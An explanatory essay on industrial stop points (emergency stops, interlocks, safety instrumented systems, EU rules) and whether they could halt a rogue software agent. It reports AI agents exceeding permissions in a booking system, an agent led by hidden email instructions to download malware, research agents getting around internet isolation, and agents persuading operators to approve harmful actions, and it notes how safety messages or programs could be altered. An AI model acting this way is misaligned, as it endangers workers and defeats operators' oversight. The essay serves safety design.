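# Human stop points in automated factories and their digital twins, and whether they could halt a rogue software agent

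## How an automated plant is controlled, and what can be stopped

An automated plant is a factory, refinery, waterworks or similar site where computers run the machinery from moment to moment, while people set targets, monitor the work and make repairs. Engineers call these computers and their networks operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the office computers that handle email and invoices. A mistake in OT can burn a worker or burst a vessel, so plants have many stop points, which are places where a person or a device can halt a machine, a process, a command or a program. Examples include the red button beside a robot, a switch that cuts off a heater at a temperature limit, a manager's signature on a new recipe, and a network cable that a technician can unplug.

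Some companies now connect software agents to such sites. These are programs, usually built around a language model, that choose actions and carry them out through tools such as databases, email accounts and control software. Whether the existing stop points would stop a misbehaving agent depends a good deal on where they are located.

### One control loop in a heated tank

A control loop can keep a tank of liquid at 80 °C. Steam flowing through a jacket around the tank heats the liquid, and a valve controls the flow. A sensor measures the liquid's temperature and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives motors, valves and heaters. The PLC compares the reading with the target, called the set point, and sends a command to the steam valve, which is the actuator, the device that acts on the process. The valve adjusts the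 steam flow, the sensor measures the new temperature, and the loop repeats.

The PLC's rule can be very simple. Suppose it is:

valve opening = 30% + 5% × (set point − measured temperature)

At 76 °C the valve is half open, at 82 °C it closes to 20%, and at 86 °C it shuts. Real controllers work on the same principle but usually add terms for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. Nobody could approve each movement of the valve. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute, gives cycle times for such loops from milliseconds to minutes, and notes that people may be unable to meet the timing reliably.

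The formula does not test whether 80 was a sensible number. If someone types 120 instead, the same arithmetic opens the valve fully and holds it there until the liquid reaches 106 °C. Engineers therefore add interlocks, fixed rules in wiring or software that block an action unless set conditions hold. For example, an interlock can keep the steam valve shut unless the stirrer is turning and the tank is full. An operator can also switch the loop from automatic to manual and set the valve by hand. Many hazardous processes also have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, which shuts the process down at a dangerous limit.

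### From the valve up to the office

A plant contains many such loops, and the measurement in some loops is used to determine the set point of the next. Engineers commonly use the Purdue Model to arrange a plant's equipment and computers in levels, with the screens, schedules and business systems above the loops.

| Purdue level | What sits there | In the tank example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Temperature sensor, steam valve, stirrer |
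| 1 | Local controllers such as PLCs | The program that moves the steam valve |
| 2 | Operator screens and supervisory control | The screen that shows 76 °C and accepts a new set point |
| 3 | Site-wide systems for scheduling and records | The plan to run a batch at 80 °C this afternoon, and the log of past batches |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | The customer's order, the stock list, email |

An order passes down through the systems in this table. A sale in the business system becomes a batch in the schedule. The batch's recipe specifies a temperature, which becomes a set point in the PLC, and the valve moves. A write path is any route by which a program's output can change a setting on real equipment. In some plants this path is automatic from top to bottom, while in others it includes an operator who reads the schedule and types in the number.

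Network engineers can restrict or remove a write path. NIST recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a computer on level 4 cannot connect directly to a PLC. A one-way gateway is stricter, because it passes data in only one direction. If it is placed between levels 2 and 3, temperature readings can go up for analysis, but no set point can come back down through it. However, firms want remote access and live production data, and NIST observes that the resulting connections leave OT significantly less isolated than it was in older plants. A digital twin, a computer model of the plant kept up to date with live data, can add another connection, since some twins also send changes back to the plant.

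Software agents mostly start near the top of the table. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cyber security agency wrote with partner agencies, places language models typically on the business levels, where they may use data exported from the plant. The trade site TechTarget likewise describes today's industrial agents as coordinators that check stock, route work orders and recommend repairs, but seldom control machines. Several levels therefore separate most agents from a valve. This is current practice, however, and TechTarget expects more autonomy in settings where the work is repetitive and the risks are bounded.

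### In, on and out of the loop

People in the industry also talk about a human "in the loop" when they discuss who has a say over an automatic action. *Industrial Agentic AI Success Centers on the Evolving Role of People*, from the market-research firm ABI Research, sets out three positions for factories.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. A maintenance agent might propose running the tank at 75 °C to spare a worn pump, but the temperature doesn't change until the shift engineer accepts. When Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy, let AI models attack a mock manufacturing plant in its laboratory, people approved every action that could have a physical effect, according to Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*. This safeguard fails if the person approves a harmful action. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, describes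 cases in which an agent's confident, polished explanation led operators to do so.

With a human on the loop, the automation acts while a person monitors it. A control-room operator watching the tank and twenty others steps in when an alarm sounds, but she does not approve valve movements. The protection this gives depends on speed, and CISA warns that where AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it.

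When people are out of the loop, nobody approves or monitors what the system does. The usual example is a machine shop that cuts standard parts overnight with the lights off, known in the trade as a lights-out or dark factory. These are less common than the publicity suggests. Quality Magazine reports that most manufacturers are not pursuing lights-out operation across their sites, because full autonomy is expensive and suits large volumes of highly standardised products. Even the literature on dark factories often discusses the role of people. The review *Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), for example, is about how human expertise keeps such plants adaptable.

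A single plant normally has all of these arrangements at once. For the heated tank, people are out of the loop for the valve's position, on the loop for alarms and in the loop for a change of recipe. So the assurance that a plant "has a human in the loop" means little unless we know which action the person approves, and at which level.

### Four things that all go by the name of stopping

When somebody in a plant shouts "stop it", the "it" may be a machine, a process, a route for commands or a program.

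Halting a machine stops its motion, as when a robot arm freezes or a stirrer stops turning. Bringing a process to its safe state means putting it in a condition in which it does no harm. For a hot tank, this might mean shutting off the steam, running cold water through the jacket and keeping the stirrer on. Cutting a write path prevents a program's output from reaching the equipment. A technician can do this by unplugging a cable, closing a firewall or withdrawing an account's permissions.

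Ending the agent means stopping the software itself, which is harder than closing a window. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that an agent consists of an AI model and a harness. The harness is the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. If an agent has been ordered to stop but its tools still work, it may still be running.

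Any of the four can succeed while another fails. Suppose the tank holds two chemicals that give off heat as they react. An agent in the scheduling system has permission to change recipe temperatures, and it sends a temperature of 120 °C instead of the recipe's 80 °C. The operator notices when the tank reaches 95 °C.

If she ends the agent, the PLC still holds the number 120 and the steam valve stays fully open. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* similarly notes that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. If she instead pulls the cable between the scheduling system and the PLC, no further commands get through, but the old one remains in force, and the agent keeps running and can still reach other systems, such as the warehouse.

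She might press the stirrer's stop button, which guarantees only that the stirrer halts at once. The tank then becomes more dangerous, because still liquid transfers heat to the jacket walls far less well than moving liquid does. Or the automatic shutdown may act first, making the tank safe by closing the steam valve and sending cold water through the jacket. But the shutdown doesn't affect the agent or close its write path, so once the crew restarts the batch, the next command could be 120 again.

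The operator may also be wrong about what she has stopped. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical logistics system in which the main screen shows that a stop order has been received, while a second agent, working on tasks delegated by the first, keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre seems to have had such cases in mind in its August 2026 guidance. According to Gulf News's report on the guidance, emergency controls may have to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, because ending an agent's own processes may not be enough.

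### Why the safe state may need power

Switching equipment off does not always make it safe. It usually does for a drill or a conveyor belt, but in the tank with the two chemicals, the reaction makes its own heat, so shutting the steam valve does not stop it.

As a rule of thumb, many reactions double their speed with every 10 °C, so a rise from 80 °C to 110 °C makes the liquid release heat about eight times as fast. The cooling jacket removes heat roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the liquid and the cooling water. With water at 20 °C, that difference grows from 60 degrees to 90, so the jacket removes only about one and a half times as much heat. At some point during the rise, the reaction can start releasing heat faster than the jacket removes it, and from then on the temperature climbs by itself. A pump for the cooling water and a motor for the stirrer keep the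 liquid below that point, and both need electricity. Someone who cut the power to the whole building as a precaution would stop the pump and stirrer along with the hazard.

Cutting power can also make some other equipment more dangerous. Fans that clear solvent vapour from a paint booth have to keep running after the painting stops. A heavy rotating drum stops much sooner if its drive brakes it than if it loses power and coasts. An arm that holds up a load by motor force alone will drop it when the power fails, so designers fit brakes that electricity holds open and springs close when the power is lost.

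Designers choose how each device behaves when power fails, such as a steam valve that a spring closes or a cooling valve that a spring opens. NIST calls this general approach fail-to-a-known-state design, in which equipment responds to a fault by going to a condition that prevents injury and destruction and does not set off further hazards. Where a system needs an orderly shutdown, NIST suggests considering backup power. It also notes that losing network communication can trigger a fail-safe response, so a technician who pulls a cable to block an agent may also shut down a production line. A shutdown is sometimes the right outcome, but the plant should decide that beforehand. Many continuous processes cannot stop and restart without disturbing production, and their operators plan outages days or weeks ahead.

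Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams must define approved exit states for robots that act with some autonomy, so that withdrawing a robot's authorization leads to the correct response. Withdrawing authorization changes what the software may do next, but it doesn't determine what the arm should do with the part it is holding.

### Rogue agents, and the claim to be tested

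A rogue agent is a software agent that acts outside its instructions or permissions, whether through error, manipulation or its own planning. OWASP uses the term more narrowly, associating rogue agents with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes them as compromised or misaligned agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. These narrower definitions would exclude an agent that misread a work order. The wide definition is more useful for stopping agents, because an agent that made this mistake could still send 120 to the PLC and make the tank just as hot.

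An example of plain error comes from a press report that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, commented on in August 2026. A user had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes, and it made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo that. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) gives an example of manipulation, in which hidden instructions in a phishing email lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An agent's own planning is harder to establish from outside, but Homeland Security News Wire recounts a plausible case from July 2026, when OpenAI's research agents found ways around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and reached another company's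 systems.

The trade press has started to worry about rogue agents in factories, as in *Are Rogue AI Agents Pushing the Buttons on Your Shop Floor?* (Wilk, Scimeca and colleagues, 2026). The natural reassuring answer, and the claim to be tested here, is that an automated plant has so many stop points that a person or a device could halt a rogue agent at one of them.

Some arithmetic supports the claim. In engineering, a protection's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not work when needed. Suppose ten stop points lie between an agent and a dangerous outcome, and each fails one time in ten, which is a poor rate. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰), so even bad protections look excellent when there are enough of them.

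This assumes that the ten stop points are independent and that all of them lie in the agent's way. Suppose instead that one stolen password, false sensor reading or power cut would disable all ten, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and that the chance of this happening when they are needed is one in a hundred. The chance that nothing stops the agent is then about one in a hundred, and adding ten more stop points with the same weakness would barely change it. A stop point also adds no protection if it is on a machine the agent never touches or if it acts after the tank has burst.

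## The emergency stop of a robot cell

A robot cell is a fenced area where a robot arm works, usually with a conveyor or turntable that brings it parts and a gate for maintenance staff. It has emergency stop buttons, red on a yellow background, at the operator's panel, beside the gate and on the handheld unit that technicians use to program the arm. The international standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce a hazard to people, the machine or the work in progress. The emergency stop is probably the most familiar stop point in a factory, and it is one of the hardest for a rogue agent to interfere with, mainly because of how engineers wire it.

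### From the button to the brakes

An emergency stop button has two pairs of electrical contacts that stay closed while the robot cell runs. A safety relay in the control cabinet sends a small current through each pair and monitors it. When a worker hits the button, both pairs open and the currents stop. Within a few hundredths of a second, the relay opens its own output contacts. The drives, which are the electronic units that feed the robot's motors, then lose the signal that allows them to produce torque. The spring-closed brakes in the arm's joints also lose their current and clamp shut.

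Every step in this chain works by cutting off a current, so a cut cable, a loose terminal or a dead power supply stops the cell just as pressing the button does. Two sets of contacts protect against the opposite fault, where current keeps flowing when it shouldn't, for example because a crushed cable has joined two wires. The healthy channel still opens, and because the two channels no longer match, the relay blocks any restart until someone repairs the fault.

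Contacts can also stick. The previous edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), requires "direct opening action", which means that rigid parts push the contacts open without relying on a spring, so a firm push can break a light weld between them. Somebody still has to test the whole chain from time to time. Mark Eitzman, a safety manager interviewed in Control Design's *What is an emergency stop?* (2023), recommends more frequent tests where the risk is higher, but notes that each test puts stress on the equipment.

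Larger cells often use a safety controller instead of the relay. This is a PLC with duplicate processors that check each other, and engineers program it to set which buttons, gates and sensors stop which machines. It is more flexible than a relay, but somebody could change its program.

### Latching, reset and span of control

The button latches, so it stays down after the worker lets go. IEC (2026), the International Electrotechnical Commission's current standard for electrical emergency stop devices, covers only devices with a mechanical latch. ISO 13850 requires that, while the stop is in force, no start command can take effect on the operations it has halted. This may be the standard's most useful clause for stopping a rogue agent, because the arm would stay where it is even if the agent sent a thousand start commands a second.

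To release the button, someone has to twist it or pull it out by hand. The 2006 edition requires them to do this at the button that was pressed, so that a person in a distant office cannot clear a stop without seeing the cell. The release only permits a restart, for which Eitzman describes a separate and deliberate manual command. The machine's instructions must also tell the crew to inspect the machine before they reset the button.

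However, inspecting the arm won't reveal that a scheduling system sent it a bad job, so a restart can repeat the movement, as with the tank's recipe. The button also doesn't make it safe to climb inside for a repair. ISO 13850 explicitly excludes it as a measure against unexpected start-up, which is why maintenance staff switch off the energy supply at an isolator and padlock it.

Each button has a span of control, the set of machines it halts. By default, this is the whole machine. Designers may choose smaller or overlapping spans if stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production needlessly, but people at the button must be able to tell what it will stop. In a typical cell, the button would halt the arm, the turntable and the conveyor that feeds them, and leave the next cell running. This works for a jammed pallet but much less well for a faulty scheduling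 agent, which might send the same bad job to twelve cells. A worker who presses one button would stop only one of those cells, and someone would have to go to the other eleven.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways for a machine to stop:

- **Category 0:** the power to the motors and other actuators goes off immediately, and the machine coasts or its mechanical brakes stop it.
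- **Category 1:** the motors use their power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off.
- **Category 2:** the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, and the power stays on.

The trade magazine Control Design uses a cold rolling mill as an example of where category 1 is appropriate. The mill holds sheet metal under high tension, and the sheet could break if power were lost suddenly with the tension still in it. A controlled stop lowers the tension before cutting the power. The magazine recommends category 0 for a fire. Category 2 suits an ordinary pause, such as when hydraulic oil has to keep circulating or a technician wants to move the machine forward a little at a time.

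An emergency stop may be category 0 or 1, but not 2. After a category 2 stop, the motors still have power and only the control system holds the arm still. A fault or a wrong command in that system could move the arm again while someone is reaching in to free a colleague. Once the power is off, the motors cannot move the arm, whatever command the control system sends.

Category 1 also has a short gap of this kind, because the ordinary drive does the braking. *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*, from the German drive maker SEW-EURODRIVE, matches category 0 to a drive function called safe torque off (STO) and category 1 to safe stop 1 (SS1). In the timed version of SS1, the drive receives a command to brake and a timer removes the torque a moment later, whether or not the arm has slowed. If the timer allows 0.6 seconds and faulty software in the drive keeps the tool moving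 at 2 m/s, the tool travels another 1.2 m before the torque goes off. The brakes start to work only after that. Another version of SS1 monitors the deceleration and removes the torque as soon as the speed departs from the planned curve.

Whichever category the designer picks, ISO 13850 requires that a person can press the button without having to consider the consequences. The stirrer's stop button on the heated tank would not meet this requirement for an emergency stop. The standard also forbids emergency stops that create additional hazards, so designers keep some equipment running through the stop, such as a magnetic chuck that holds a heavy workpiece. Machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk are exempt.

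### Why the button comes second to guards and sensors

The button's main weakness is that stopping the robot this way is slow, mostly because a person has to react first. Suppose the robot's tool moves at 2 m/s, a person standing at the panel takes 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and press the button, and the robot then brakes evenly to a halt in 0.5 seconds. These figures are illustrative but not extreme.

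distance before the press = 2 m/s × 1.5 s = 3.0 m

distance while braking = ½ × 2 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.5 m

total = 3.5 m

Most industrial arms cannot reach that far from their base, so the tool could cross much of the cell before it stopped. Better brakes would hardly help, because even a robot that stopped instantly would already have travelled 3 m. If the worker first has to walk 4 m to the button at 1.6 m/s, the tool travels another 5 m in those 2.5 seconds.

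ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as a complementary measure, which designers must not use in place of guards and other safety functions. Fences and automatic sensors should prevent injuries before anyone needs the button, which is there for hazards the designer didn't foresee.

When a technician must work within reach of a live arm to teach it a new movement, ISO 10218 (the safety standard for industrial robots) limits the tool's speed to 0.25 m/s. At that speed and the same braking rate, the tool in the example travels about 0.4 m before stopping. The technician also holds a switch in its middle position, and the robot stops if they let go or clench their hand.

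A light curtain can stop the robot without waiting for a person to react. It is a row of infrared beams across an opening, such as the gap where a worker loads parts. When a hand or body breaks a beam, the curtain switches off two signals to the safety relay or safety controller, and the robot stops. If the curtain and relay together need 0.05 seconds, the tool travels 0.1 m in that time and another 0.5 m while braking. The total is 0.6 m, compared with 3.5 m with the button.

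The curtain still has to be far enough away that nobody reaches the moving tool before it has stopped. The current edition of ISO 13855, from 2024, gives the minimum distance as:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

K is the speed at which a person approaches, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a quickly reaching hand. T is the total time from when the beam is broken to when the dangerous movement ends. D_DS allows for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before the curtain detects it, and Z covers allowances specific to the installation, such as measurement tolerances. The 2010 edition had a single allowance, C, in place of D_DS and Z.

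For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm thick, the reaching allowance is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. If T is 0.55 seconds, the walking speed is 1,600 mm per second and there is no extra allowance, the curtain must stand (1,600 × 0.55) + 128 = 1,008 mm from the nearest point the tool can reach. If worn brakes later raise T to 0.8 seconds, the curtain will be 400 mm too close, even though it still works as before.

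However, a light curtain detects people, not bad commands. If an agent sends the robot a job that drives its tool into a fixture or ruins a thousand parts, nobody breaks a beam, so the cell keeps running. Stopping it then depends on limits in the robot's own controller or on a person who notices and presses the button.

In 2025, ISO replaced the 2011 editions of both parts of ISO 10218, one covering the robot and the other the complete application. The emergency stop keeps its supporting role. The new editions specify in more detail which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable each must be, whereas the old ones relied on a general requirement. They also include the rules for robots that share space with people without a fence, which were previously in a separate technical specification. These rules set limits on speed, distance and contact force. The new editions also cover cybersecurity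 where it affects safety, which is more relevant to software agents. Designers now have to consider whether unauthorised access to the robot's controls could create a hazard.

### Could plant software alter the stop?

The answer depends on how the signal travels.

| Type of stop | What carries the signal | What plant software could alter | If the connection fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-wired | Two pairs of wires and a safety relay | Nothing between the button and the relay's outputs | The cell stops |
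| Networked | Safety messages on the plant network, read by a safety controller | The safety program, if the software gains engineering access | The cell stops |
| Wireless | Safety messages by radio | The same as for a networked stop | The cell stops |
| Button on a screen | An ordinary control program | The whole function | The command may never arrive |

A fixed-function relay has no program for an agent to modify. Someone could defeat it by connecting a wire across its terminals, but this has to be done by hand. The drive beyond the relay does contain software, which controls the braking in a timed category 1 stop until the timer runs out.

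Networked stops send a steady stream of short messages, each with a counter and a checksum. The receiver treats a late, missing or damaged message as a stop, so a program that floods the network will halt the cell rather than keep the arm moving. The checksum protects against accidental errors but is weaker against forgery, because the common safety protocols were not designed around secret keys. An intruder who knows the format could in principle construct a valid message. A more direct attack would be to change the safety controller's program so that a button no longer stops a particular machine. Passwords and key switches guard against this, but how well depends on how carefully the plant's staff use them.

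Wireless stops raise the same concerns. Eitzman suggests that maintenance staff who work on live equipment should consider carrying one, which makes sense when the nearest fixed button is behind them. But staff could also mistake a unit with a flat battery, or one paired with a different machine, for a working one, because they look the same. The 2006 edition of the ISO standard warns designers that people may confuse active and inactive controls on portable units.

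The stop icon on an operator's screen may look like the physical emergency stop button, but it sends a request through the ordinary control program. An agent with permission to change that program could change what the icon does.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It binds manufacturers, and much of its text on stopping resembles the ISO standard. Emergency stops must be available at all times, stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and serve as a backup to other safeguards. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous.

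Newer rules cover autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts. A human supervisor must be able to receive information and alerts from the machine remotely. The supervisor's remote commands may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, and only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are operational. The machine must not operate unless the supervisory function is active. Its own control system must carry out the safety functions by itself, even when orders come through the remote link. This narrow list of commands seems a good model for software agents too. An agent that took over the supervisor's account could start and stop the forklift at bad moments, but it could not use that account to switch off the obstacle sensors.

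The Machinery Regulation requires that connecting another device to a machine, including a remote one, does not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. They must also prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, whether made by an operator or by the machine's own learning.

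In January 2026, the farm machinery industry and other signatories asked for more time on some of these rules in CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026). According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the request would postpone the corruption rules and a related duty to keep software logs to 11 December 2027, in line with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The EU amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 but left the January 2027 date unchanged.

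That amendment came through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, whose main purpose was to change the AI Act of 2024. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This requirement applies to the AI system itself, but a robot's emergency stop halts the arm and leaves the software running, so a manufacturer cannot assume that the emergency stop satisfies Article 14.

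Before the Omnibus, Article 14 would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where only a few articles apply, and Article 14 is not one of them. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the chapter of the AI Act containing Article 14, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Some form of the stop-button clause should therefore return, although its wording is not settled. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, the change means that a machine's manufacturer should not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

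The Omnibus also delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules for everyone else. For AI in other products, such as lifts, they now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes critical infrastructure among those uses, so Article 14 may apply to some AI in a waterworks before its equivalent applies to a robot cell. It also notes that the dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready.

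In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to this gap. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise the driver's colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage, and no record lets the driver or a safety representative find out why. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

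They are right that the guarantee is missing, but "gap" slightly overstates the problem. The Machinery Regulation has its own rules for machines with self-evolving behaviour or varying levels of autonomy, which apply before 2028. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for a year. But the data rule would not help the forklift driver much, because the data are kept only to answer a reasoned request from a national authority.

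An agent that only schedules work for a robot cell may fall outside the high-risk rules. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks, or that would endanger people or property if it malfunctioned. Its recitals exclude systems used solely for automation or performance optimisation. In that case, the legal requirements apply mostly to the cell, which has to stay safe when a remote device connects to it. Cells already on the market before 20 January 2027 can remain under the old directive. Connecting an agent to one of these would bring the cell under the new rules only if the connection were a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that adds a hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures.

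## The automatic shutdown system of a chemical reactor

A robot's emergency stop button works only if a person notices the danger and reaches the button. In a chemical reactor, the pressure can pass a dangerous limit while the operator is looking at another screen. Plants with such hazards therefore rely on a safety instrumented system (SIS), which acts automatically.

In this example, a pump slowly feeds one liquid into a sealed steel reactor that holds another. The two react and release heat, which cooling water in a jacket carries away. If the cooling fails, the liquid gets hotter and its vapour raises the pressure. The reactor normally runs at 5 bar and is designed to withstand 10. An alarm sounds at 7 bar, the SIS acts at 8, and a relief valve opens at 10. These pressures and the failure rates below are illustrative.

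### How the high-pressure trip works

Engineers call an automatic shutdown a trip. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2009), which reprints the 2003 edition of the process industry's international standard, divides an SIS into sensors, a logic solver and final elements. On this reactor, the sensor is a pressure transmitter, the logic solver is a safety version of a PLC, and the final element is a valve on the feed pipe. While the pressure is below 8 bar, the logic solver sends current to a small electric valve, which keeps compressed air in the feed valve's actuator. The air holds the feed valve open against a spring. At 8 bar, the logic solver cuts the current, the air escapes and the spring closes the feed valve. A power cut closes it in the same way.

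The trip point must be far enough below the design limit to allow for measurement error and any pressure rise after the feed stops. Suppose the transmitter can read 0.2 bar too low, and the liquid already in the reactor adds another 1 bar after the feed stops. The pressure then peaks at 9.2 bar if the trip is set at 8 bar, but a trip at 9 bar would let it reach 10.2 bar, which exceeds the design limit.

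Designers also have to specify what counts as a successful shutdown. The standard's guidance, *IS/IEC 61511-2* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2003), says that cutting the steam to below 10% within a minute may be enough on a heater, while other processes need a tight shut-off within seconds. The specification also covers pumps and stirrers. For this reactor, the safe state is a closed feed valve with the stirrer and cooling water still running.

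Once the SIS has made the process safe, the 2003 edition normally requires the process to stay in that state until someone performs a reset. It also normally requires a manual control, such as a push button, that operates the final elements independently of the logic solver. An operator can then close the feed valve even if the logic solver has crashed or is running the wrong program.

The trip responds to pressure, regardless of the cause. If a rogue agent sent the reactor a recipe that raised the pressure too high, the feed valve would close just as it would after a pump failure, even if nobody had noticed the agent. But the SIS protects only against hazards that its sensors measure. If the agent ordered the wrong ingredient and the reactor made a toxic product at a pressure of 5 bar, this trip would not act.

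### Why plants separate it from ordinary control

The PLC that regulates the feed and cooling could easily also compare the pressure with 8 bar, but a failure in that PLC may be why the pressure is rising. The guidance gives the example of a single valve that serves both ordinary control and shutdown. If the valve sticks open, it can both cause the dangerous condition and prevent the SIS from ending it.

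There are more practical reasons too. Engineers change ordinary control programs far more often than shutdown programs, and separation means that they don't have to recheck the SIS after each change. It also makes access easier to restrict. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), from an industry group, describes four degrees of separation:

| Arrangement | What the SIS keeps to itself | What it shares with ordinary control |
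| --- | --- | --- |
| Air-gapped | Logic solver, wiring modules, network, engineering computer | Nothing |
| Interfaced | The same | A data link, typically a simple serial one |
| Integrated | Logic solver and wiring modules | The network, and sometimes the engineering computer |
| Common | Wiring modules, and sometimes a processor | The logic solver |

In 2017 the association described air-gapped systems as a legacy concept. It said integrated systems were increasingly prevalent and common systems were still few, and it warned that cyber risk rises with integration. An agent on the business network has no electronic route into an air-gapped SIS, although a technician might still carry an infected laptop to it. In an integrated system with one engineering computer, that computer can hold the programs for both the cooling and the trip, separated by passwords.

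### Integrity levels and proof tests

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that acts only occasionally, the level depends on its average probability of failure on demand (PFD). The risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD.

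| Level | Average PFD | Risk reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function from sensor to valve, so a function with an excellent logic solver and a poor valve can still reach only SIL 1. Under the 2003 edition, designers should avoid SIL 4 where reasonably practicable because it is so hard to achieve and maintain. They should consider making the process itself safer or adding other protection.

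The failures that matter most are dangerous and undetected. For example, the feed valve may corrode in the open position. Since the valve is supposed to be open, nobody notices until a trip or a test. Let λ be the rate of such failures for the whole function, and T the time between proof tests, which are tests meant to reveal hidden faults. A failure is equally likely at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval:

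PFD ≈ λT/2

With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), this gives:

PFD ≈ (2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760) / 2 ≈ 0.0088

On average, the function would fail about once in 114 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. The probability of failure is close to zero just after a test and rises to about 0.0175 just before the next one. If the plant tested every two years instead, the average would be 0.0175 and the function would drop to SIL 1. Some plants can test only when they shut down for maintenance, perhaps every three years, so according to the guidance they may need more redundant equipment.

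A test also has to find the faults, so the standard requires tests of the sensor, the logic solver and the final element. A technician who only simulates a high reading and watches the logic solver respond would miss the corroded valve. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2024) includes a term for faults that an incomplete test misses. Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of dangerous faults and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years. The 90% contribute 0.0079 to the average PFD, and the other 10% contribute 0.0088 because they stay hidden ten times as long. The total is 0.0167, which is in the SIL 1 range, although the test records may show no problems.

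Testing a running plant can also mean bypassing the trip. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, count this separately as planned downtime, when staff know the function is unavailable. Eight hours of bypass a year would add about 0.0009 to the PFD. A forgotten bypass is far worse because the trip then fails every time. The 2003 edition therefore requires key locks or passwords on bypass switches, and an alarm or procedure that alerts the operator to a bypass.

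### Adding a second channel

The plant could install a second transmitter, logic solver and feed valve, identical to the existing ones, so that either set can stop the feed. If the two channels fail independently, it seems natural to square 0.0088, which gives about 0.00008. The correct figure is slightly higher. Both channels have gone untested for the same time, so they are both at their worst just before the test. Averaging the squared probability over the year gives:

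PFD ≈ (λT)²/3 ≈ 0.0001

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, derive the same factor of one third from the average time each failure lasts before the next test. With identical tests on all channels, that average is one half of the test interval for the first failure, one third for the second and one quarter for the third.

Real channels share more than their test dates. The same technician may set both transmitters wrongly, or the same sticky liquid may clog both of their connecting pipes. Engineers often represent this with a beta factor (β), the fraction of dangerous failures that disable both channels at once. If β is 5%, then:

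PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λT]²/3 + βλT/2 ≈ 0.00009 + 0.00044 ≈ 0.0005

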